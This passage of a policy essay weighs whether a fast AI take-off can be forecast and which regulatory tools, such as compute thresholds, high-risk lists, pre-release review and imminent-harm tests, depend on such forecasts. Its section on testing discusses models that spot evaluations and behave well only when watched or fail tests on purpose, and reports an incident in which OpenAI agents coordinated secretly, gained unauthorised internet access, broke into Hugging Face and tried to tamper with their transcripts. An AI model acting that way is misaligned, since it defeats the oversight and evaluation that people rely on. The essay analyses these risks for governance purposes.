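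The two groups nearly agreed, with medians of 20.5 and 18 per cent, when asked to suppose that AI systems had become better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. Success on day-long research tasks would have changed their forecasts much less, partly because many participants already expected it by 2027. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled makes 8 per cent look low, but participants were asked about a threefold increase, so the finding does not settle the question. The exact medians don't mean much because there were only 18 participants.

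A much larger panel gave later dates for a different event, the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. Participants estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year in which they would agree if that happened.

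The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the event would happen and named 2050 as the year, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 if it happened at all. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 per cent chance, but named 2047.

The panel's definition of AGI requires that the system be sold, so a fast take-off inside a company could happen before the dates the panel forecast. A regulator who took 2050 as the deadline for having rules ready could be decades late even if the panel was right.

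The institute's panels have also tended to underestimate short-term progress. In the April and May survey, experts expected the best 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The median expert predicted the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If it had grown from May at the rate Kinniment and colleagues now report for 50 per cent horizons, it would have reached eight hours in about five months.

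The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar forecasting error. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. That was only five of the set's 15 problems, but experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

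These misses suggest that the panel's date for AGI is too late, though they don't show by how much. AI could beat forecasts on one benchmark after another and still take decades to do every office job well. Larger surveys of researchers aren't stable either. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys held a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved earlier by 13 years, and the median date for the full automation of labour by 48 years. Rewording the question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

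### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it includes many numbers. Published in April 2025, the scenario has AI take over all coding at AI companies early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its predictions for 2025 with events. Most qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the measured quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, further data had raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

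The grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58 to 66 per cent by averaging over categories of prediction, which they think is better. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. They were also grading their own predictions, though they published an unflattering result.

Their forecasts have moved a good deal since then.

| When they made the forecast | Forecast |
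|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario places the take-off in 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown |

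The Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. This is close to full automation, although people might still add something at such a company.

METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the latest revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. That lead is uncertain because METR's range for the total speed-up is wide. Even if AI's share of the speed-up is held at 80 per cent, the range implies that AI has made progress between 1.2 and 2.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

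The scenario looked too fast in February and slightly too slow in November. Both assessments can be right, because the first mainly covers benchmarks and other measured quantities, while the second covers how much AI speeds up research. This is a good record for a detailed forecast made 19 months earlier, and in the short term it is better than that of the expert panels. But it covers only the years before the take-off, and nobody has yet been able to test the part of the scenario that matters most to a regulator, in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence within a year.

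If full automation arrives in mid-2027, as forecast, adding the median wait of 17.3 months puts the explosion in December 2028. Even with every parameter known, chance alone would spread the date from about April 2028 to February 2030 if each improvement doubled software quality. With r uncertain, there is an 11 per cent chance that the explosion comes after mid-2032 and a 26 per cent chance that it never comes. If full automation arrived two years later, all these dates would be two years later too. The calculation also assumes that the equation is right and that nobody reacts.

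Even people who have read the same evidence disagree. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030 after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

### Whether steady trends make AI predictable

Many measures of AI progress have followed smooth curves for years, which is a good reason to think AI is more predictable than all this suggests. Sarma and colleagues agree that some trends help predict the future, particularly growth in computing power and the regular improvement of models as it increases. Time horizons have also grown roughly exponentially, and we can test the argument against their recent history.

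In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about one hour. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives three doubling times that a forecaster might have used to extend the trend.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 210 days, the long-run figure | 7.5 hours |
| 185 days, the figure for 2024 | 10 hours |
| 135 days, the figure for 2025 | 23 hours |

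Public models now reach up to 27 hours, although METR measured this on a new set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. Only the fastest of the three rates comes close to this figure. The doubling time has since fallen to about 110 days, so the trend has become steeper. Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on another test, which models took without access to external tools, but it had too little earlier data to be sure.

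The long-run trend was still fairly useful. Getting from 7.5 to 27 hours takes fewer than two doublings, so at today's pace the forecast was only about seven months behind. That error would hardly matter to someone planning a power station, but a whole fast take-off could happen within that time.

Forecasters also have to decide which trend to extend. Chan and colleagues assume that time horizons will keep doubling about every three months and conclude that AI could complete months-long research tasks by mid-2028. Cotra instead extends the acceleration itself. If it keeps compounding, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds any human researcher, before the end of 2027. Both start from measured trends, but Cotra's extrapolation reaches much more capable AI at least six months earlier.

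## Predicting what a much more capable system could do

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He had "only analogies to point to", such as the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two, or even a day or two, after that.

Regulators who knew the date of a take-off would know when their rules had to be ready, but not whether those rules should cover banks, power grids, laboratories that make DNA to order, or something nobody had thought of regulating.

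### Why nobody can foresee every move

Vinge first met this problem as a novelist. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the website LessWrong, quotes his account of proposing a story about the first human with amplified intelligence to the editor John Campbell, who replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

The article uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could make that move yourself and play as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they had to build it without being able to foresee its exact moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that AI systems designing better successors likewise have to approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what it will do. A company therefore can't solve the problem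 by asking its best system to predict the next one.

The result of a chess game is much easier to predict than the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines watching Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. An amateur would guess the same moves for both players, but would still expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can be confident of getting there.

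*Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. You estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Your predictions for any single turn are therefore the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed, whereas the same kind of surprise from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

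A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that there is nothing strange about this, because someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can also predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on. The objection is a good one, and it shows that such predictions require knowing the system's goal and having evidence that it can reach that goal in varying circumstances. We had both for Kasparov, because the rules of chess define winning and he had a long record of doing it. A new AI system might have neither a known goal nor a record. If we don't know its goal, we can predict very little about the outcome from knowing that it is highly capable.

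### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents the argument about smarter agents as a formal impossibility result. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets out to show that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter system, even if they know its final goals. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
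2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The third step assumes that predicting a decision takes as much intelligence as making it. A commenter on Arbital's article points out that anyone could, in principle, work through Deep Blue's program on paper. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. But an AI developer can run a second copy of a system on a computer and watch what it does. The copy predicts the original well only if both receive the same inputs, which is hard to arrange once the original is dealing with real people.

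The proof also works only if "decisions" means all decisions. If a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses can win on its next move, a child can predict where it will play. The argument therefore shows that some decisions will surprise us, but not that the important ones will. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This doesn't follow, because safety depends on outcomes, and we can sometimes rule out a bad outcome without predicting the actions. A program that can only output legal chess moves is harmless however well it plays. Nobody can show that every action available to a system with internet access and many users is harmless, so the conclusion may well be true, but this proof doesn't establish it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reuses the proof,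 with the same gap, in discussing whether people can control AI.

The argument does support the more modest conclusion that nobody can write down every plan a superintelligence might use and check them one by one. This matters for rules built on lists of harms.

### The surprises of 2026

Today's AI systems are not superintelligent, but their abilities have already surprised experts. In mid-2025, the big news in AI mathematics was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the annual rate of the previous best year, which had four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal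 Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Even specialists in the relevant methods had not expected the solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens writes of having thought one of them "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a personal favourite trick in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. OpenAI didn't know which problems its model could solve either, and found out by trying about 4,000 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

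It was also hard to tell what the new ability would lead to. In October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results, though he expected some of the ideas to become useful eventually. By early December, according to the news summaries in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, Anthropic had announced that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Aaronson had been writing about different results, so this didn't prove him wrong. But a regulator who had dismissed AI mathematics as harmless in October would have had to reconsider within two months.

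Meanwhile, models that solved research problems were failing at puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, scored low on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal and plan. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of them.

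| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | under 1% | no figure |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The set-up is the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted version also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the software too much credit for the September result, since the standard score also rose by more than 60 points in six months.

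The gap between the two columns shows that a low score on a test for dangerous AI abilities may mean only that the testers used poor tools. Someone with better tools could get much better performance from the same model.

### Why the order matters

The same set of abilities can be more or less dangerous depending on which arrives first. Chan and colleagues worry that models with dangerous biological abilities might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself. Chan and colleagues point out that people still have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. In cyber security, attack and defence both happen mostly on computers, so they might keep pace with each other.

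Two forecasters could therefore agree on when AI will match experts in every field but disagree about how dangerous the period before then will be. A forecaster who expects good safeguards a year before AI gains dangerous biological abilities will expect much less danger than one who expects the safeguards a year after.

### What tests of current models can miss

A capability test measures the model that takes it, and the result may be almost useless for predicting what a model several generations later could do, even if progress is smooth. Suppose a harmful plan has 50 steps and fails if any one step fails.

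| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Suppose a plan has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A model with a 90 per cent chance of completing each step would fail almost every time, and its testers might reasonably call it harmless. If its error rate fell tenfold, to 1 per cent, it would succeed more often than not. In a fast take-off, that improvement could happen between one round of tests and the next.

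Testing each step separately would give more warning, because the success rate per step rises gradually. But the testers would have to know the steps in advance. A more capable system might find a route with fewer steps, or with steps that nobody had thought to test, which is Vinge's problem again.

Tests are also weaker evidence if a model can recognise them, because an unsafe model may behave well only when it is being tested. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes the test, while an unsafe one that doesn't recognise the test passes 10 per cent of the time. A pass then lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 to 9 per cent. If an unsafe model recognises the test 80 per cent of the time and behaves well whenever it does, a pass lowers the probability only to 45 per cent.

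A model could also hide a dangerous ability by failing tests on purpose. More capable models will probably be better at telling a test from real use, so this problem is likely to get worse during a take-off.

Testers can't always trust a test's records either. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cyber security tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

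### Algorithmic black swans

The writer Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an event with an extreme impact that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. In an article for the *Washington University Law Review*, Noam Kolt uses "algorithmic black swans" for large-scale harms to society from the widespread adoption of unsafe AI. These might include failures of critical infrastructure or the gradual manipulation of public information.

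Kolt gives several reasons why such harms are hard to foresee. AI progress can be erratic. One model went from failing logic and mathematics questions to answering them almost perfectly just because researchers trained it for longer. Developers also see only the abilities they test for, so existing systems may be able to do more than anyone realises. Some harms come from how AI interacts with companies, laws and institutions, which no test of a single model would reveal. Policymakers add to the problem when they dismiss risks that seem improbable or that they can't quantify.

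Kolt recommends that regulators try to anticipate large-scale harms and use a range of measures that are unlikely to fail together. Kolt also recommends that they choose measures that can scale up, keep experimenting with new ones, and give the worst outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis.

The concept fits the effects of a fast take-off better than the take-off itself, because researchers have discussed take-off since Good's 1965 paper and forecasters already assign probabilities to it. Kolt's focus on widespread adoption is also too narrow, since a system could cause harm while only its developer was using it. And a regulator can't use the concept to decide which unforeseen harm to spend money on. Kolt's advice to use varied measures partly addresses this, because some measures help whatever the cause of the harm. For example, a hospital with a backup generator is better off whatever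 causes a power cut.

### What remains predictable

Some outcomes are impossible for any system, however intelligent. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. AI Impacts uses the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown roughly 240 million times and is as large as the disks. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because nobody can measure the ball's starting position more precisely than the width of an atom.

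But physical limits allow much of what worries regulators, including pathogens and computer attacks far worse than any so far.

Broad classes of harm are more useful, and we can predict them much as we can predict who will win a chess game without predicting the moves. If criminals told a highly capable system to steal money, we could expect it to look for weaknesses in banks' software and staff without knowing which it would find. Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thinks we might predict much more by working out the values of the people who create the first superintelligence. But this works only if the system ends up with the values its creators intended.

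We can predict what resources a much more capable system would need even when we can't predict its goals. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a hypothetical alien machine that efficiently collects and distributes energy. We could recognise that it was designed without knowing what it was for, because energy is useful for almost any purpose. An AI system with ambitious goals would similarly need computing power, electricity, money and access to other computers or to people. Intelligence can't fully replace such resources, just as a chess program far stronger than any human can still lose to a grandmaster if it starts without its queen.

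How much restricting physical resources helps depends on the harm. A system that needed robot factories or millions of running copies to cause harm would have to acquire things that regulators can count and sometimes withhold. But the design of a virus fits in a small file, and once a system had produced it, limits on chips would do little to prevent its use.

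## Which ordinary regulatory tools depend on a forecast

Regulators who can't foresee what an AI system will do could wait until it causes harm and then write a rule against that harm. The main difficulty with waiting is that technology changes faster than law, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant described it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He attributed the gap to two causes: many laws assume that technology stands still, and legislatures, agencies and courts were getting slower.

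The alternative is to legislate early. The difficulty with that is now known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

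Laws passed early can also fail to fit later technology. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. Personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once.

With most technologies, the dilemma leaves a useful middle period. Cars took decades to fill cities, which gave evidence about crashes and exhaust fumes time to build up while governments could still change course fairly cheaply. A fast AI take-off might shrink that period to weeks, and could make late control impossible rather than just expensive, as it was with cars.

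The table shows how much worse the pacing problem would get if AI progress became ten times as fast. It lists some ordinary procedures and how much progress, measured at today's rate, would happen during each one.

| Procedure | Time it takes | Progress in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| US government review of a model before release | up to 30 days | 10 months' worth |
| Period for objections when the EU changes a compute threshold | 3 months | 2.5 years' worth |
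| EU AI Act, from proposal to adoption | about 3 years | about 30 years' worth |

The last figure is only illustrative, since software might reach its limits well before then.

Winter and Bullock add that agencies need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and obtain flexible legal powers. They want governments to build this capacity now but hold off on detailed rules, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. For over a decade, for example, the International Energy Agency kept forecasting that solar power's growth would slow, while the industry grew by about 25 per cent a year. Winter and Bullock admit that their own advice also rests on a forecast, but it is a loose one: AI might transform society within ten years, and it would have military uses. Their argument suggests also asking what a government would still have from each ordinary tool if the forecast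 behind it were wrong.

### Lists of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" ones. Much of that list falls into eight areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, policing and border control. Once the requirements take effect, a company that sells AI for one of these uses will have to assess the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system.

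Whoever writes a list of high-risk uses of AI has to predict where people will use it and which uses could do serious harm. This is manageable when a product has one purpose, such as sorting job applications. The European Commission organised the EU AI Act around uses when it proposed the Act in April 2021. Prediction became much harder while the Act was still a draft, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and people could use the same system to write software, ask about an illness or draft a fraudulent email.

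Kolt criticised the American and European proposals of the time for neglecting such general-purpose systems, and for doing too little about criminals who adapt AI for their own ends and about damage to political and social institutions. EU lawmakers did add separate rules for general-purpose models, but they had about a year to do so between ChatGPT's release and their provisional agreement in December 2023. A fast take-off could take less time than that.

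A take-off would also mostly happen outside the list, because the use that matters most would be AI research inside an AI company, which isn't one of the eight areas. The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law, but only within those areas. The Act also exempts research and testing that developers do before they put a system on the market or into service. Adding AI research would therefore require an amendment, and legislators would have to see the need for it before the take-off.

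The list could still limit the damage. A power company that already logs what its AI systems do and has staff who know how to run the grid without them would be better prepared for an attack by a far more capable system than a company that had never had to think about it. This would be true even though nobody had that attack in mind when they wrote the list. Inspectors in each sector would also gain some experience of AI.

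### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations for its reporting duties, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

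Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so nobody has to wait for test results to know whether a compute threshold applies. But *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) warned that compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a proxy for its risk. A fixed threshold depends on a forecast that models trained with less compute will remain too weak to be very dangerous.

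Suppose a dangerous ability requires 10^25 operations today. The table shows how many operations it would require later. In one column, training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, as it does now. The other follows Chan and colleagues' example, in which progress accelerates after full automation.

| Months from the start | Steady progress | Accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
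| 4.5 | 5·10^24 | 5·10^24 |
| 10.5 | 2·10^24 | 1.3·10^24 |
| 14 | 1.2·10^24 | 3·10^23 |
| 17 | 7·10^23 | 2·10^22 |

After nine doublings, the ability requires about a five-hundredth of the original compute. An Nvidia H100 chip carries out very roughly 4·10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10^25 operations takes 10,000 of these chips about a month. After 17 months, 700 chips could reach the same ability in a month if progress is steady, or 20 if it accelerates. A university department might own 20 chips, so the regulator would then have to watch thousands of organisations instead of a handful.

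Even steady progress makes the threshold about 14 times too high within a year and a half, so it needs regular updates. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object. In the accelerating example, efficiency rises about 16-fold between months 14 and 17, so a threshold that was right when the Commission adopted it in month 14 would be about 16 times too high when it took effect. The Commission could allow for this by setting a lower threshold, but to choose it well, it would have to forecast the pace of the take-off.

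The table is based on the assumption that the new methods spread. A company that discovered them might keep them secret, and it would probably go on training models with as many chips as it could get. Its models would stay well above the threshold, so a compute rule is likely to fail later for the leading developers than for everyone else. But all the leaders' new models exceed the threshold whether or not a take-off has begun, so the regulator no longer learns anything when one does.

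The threshold is still an easy way to decide which companies must deal with a regulator. The agency would then have files on their models and know whom to call by the time a take-off starts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of users, so officials don't have to wait for a new threshold if they learn about such a model in time. Anderljung and Korinek consider compute only a first step, and stress that regulators need expert staff to make sense of what companies tell them.

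### Approval before release

A rule that AI models need an agency's approval before release, as new medicines do, depends on two predictions. One is that a model can do little harm before its release, and the other is that pre-release tests will show what it can do afterwards.

The second assumption was doubtful even when AI was progressing at ordinary speed. Anderljung and Korinek note that researchers had been using OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how well it worked to ask the model to "think step by step". A month of tests before release would probably have missed this.

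The United States has no law that requires approval, but President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a similar process. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a category of "covered frontier models". The head of the National Security Agency decides which models belong to it, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence.

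Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls banned foreigners from using the models and essentially forced Anthropic to withdraw them from the market, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The White House then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, and was able to launch the model broadly in July.

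The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The think tank is a strong critic of the administration. A White House official disputed that the government had cleared GPT-5.6, saying OpenAI didn't need permission. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose access to its market, so it had good reason to treat the request as an instruction.

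In August, officials showed the leading companies a fuller framework for these reviews. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) set out what outsiders didn't know about it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing sources briefed on White House meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. It reportedly does not clearly define either condition and leaves out open models, which anyone can download. OpenAI put its next model, Astra, through the review before release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

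The framework's largest gap is internal deployment. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and by then a company might have been using a model for AI research for months. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that earlier governance proposals often had the same gap. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. The company's researchers traced the agents' coordination back to early May, when they began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent this.

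The framework does affect internal use in one way, by limiting employees' access to a model for up to 30 days while the government reviews it. This gives companies a reason not to submit models. During a take-off, a developer's best model might be doing most of the developer's research. Submitting that model would mean losing much of this help for up to a month, whereas keeping it in-house would avoid review. Half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view already expected companies to keep such models to themselves.

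The classified test may also measure the wrong ability. Under the June order, a model counts as covered because of its cyber skills, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at AI research could escape review. The August framework's "national security risks" might include automated AI research, but the companies had no clear definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns more generally that developers may decline to take part, that narrow criteria may leave out important models, and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

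Even so, these reviews give officials practice with the strongest models and a reason to set up secure facilities and access logs. In an emergency, officials would need the practice, the facilities and the logs. They would also need to be free to report unwelcome results, and *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) gives some cause for concern. According to this Associated Press report, staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, now report informally to a White House office.

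Legal authority also needs to be established in advance. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export-control law was a doubtful basis for the action against Anthropic. One option was to add the models themselves to the government's list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the administration had revoked the rule that would have added model weights to that list. According to Just Security, courts would immediately stop any compulsory approval scheme without a plausible statutory basis. If a dispute over legal authority first arose during a take-off, the litigation might last the whole take-off. Congress could settle the question now without knowing when the power would be used.

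### Tests of foreseeable and imminent harm

A government can also let companies release what they like but keep the power to step in when serious harm is about to happen. Anthropic proposed a version of this in a confidential draft bill that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court.

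"Foreseeable" is probably the easier requirement to meet. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and care less about exactly how it happened. If judges read the bill this way, Commerce could rely on a broad prediction that people are able to make, such as that a system with certain abilities might escape and attack other computers, without having to predict a superintelligence's plan.

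The closed list of causes is a bigger problem, because it leaves out any danger its drafters didn't think of and some they probably considered. For example, if a few people used a vastly superhuman system to take control of a government without a cyberattack, Commerce might have no case.

"Imminent" is the hardest condition to meet in time. In the first six months of Chan and colleagues' example, progress is less than twice as fast as at the start, and Commerce would struggle to point to a specific disaster about to happen. It would have time to go to court, but it would probably lose. By month 14, the danger might be obvious. If the case then took three months, the company's software would be about 16 times as good by the end as when Commerce filed the petition, and the court would be ruling on a model the company no longer cared about.

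American judges can issue temporary orders within days, but that speed wouldn't help much if the judge still had to find that the harm was imminent. The imminence test also works badly for harms that are unlikely but enormous. A 1 per cent chance of ten million deaths within a year amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, or 2,000 times the bill's minimum, yet a judge could reasonably conclude that the harm wasn't imminent.

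The draft angered many AI safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

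Hashim's criticism of the bill's rigidity matters most for a fast take-off. The bill would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and it would override several state laws on frontier AI. Only Congress could then tighten the rules, and it usually moves more slowly than Commerce or the states. Hashim finds this indefensible from a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

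Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. Revising the wording on state laws would not by itself change the imminence test.

The draft has more merit than its critics' anger suggests. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. Hashim says it has good provisions on company security, and ways to handle escaped models and the risks of automated AI research, which many rules ignore. The court's role also addresses a real problem, since the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market four months earlier. The Center for American Progress, which has no reason to protect Anthropic's revenue, also wants courts to be able to review such decisions,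 but alongside a clear power to restrict a model temporarily.

Anderljung and Korinek suggest that, for the riskiest systems, the burden of proof might instead fall on the developer, who would have to convince a regulator that the model is safe enough. Either rule requires someone to make a forecast, but the outcomes differ when nobody can make a convincing one, which is likely during a fast take-off. Anthropic's draft lets the model stay in use until Commerce can prove the danger, while Anderljung and Korinek's proposal makes the company wait, and the public goes without the model's benefits in the meantime.

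An imminence test still suits emergencies that are already visible, such as a model that has copied itself onto computers outside the company. But a government with no other power would depend on the emergency appearing early enough, and at a small enough scale, for a court order to stop it.

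## Noticing the start in time to act

A government can use emergency powers only once someone has noticed the emergency. A fast take-off would probably begin inside one company, with systems the public had never used, and the employees who saw it first might have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Officials therefore have to decide in advance what to measure, who must report it and how sure they need to be before they act.

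### What to watch

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people can still supervise it. They describe tests of AI on research tasks as leading indicators. They warn that the number of researchers may stay high or rise until late in the automation process, because human work becomes more valuable while the last steps still depend on it. They don't rank the other indicators, so most of the order in this table is inferred from what each one measures.

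| When it is likely to move | Indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI does the work | AI scores on research tasks | Shows that automation is getting closer, but not how close it is |
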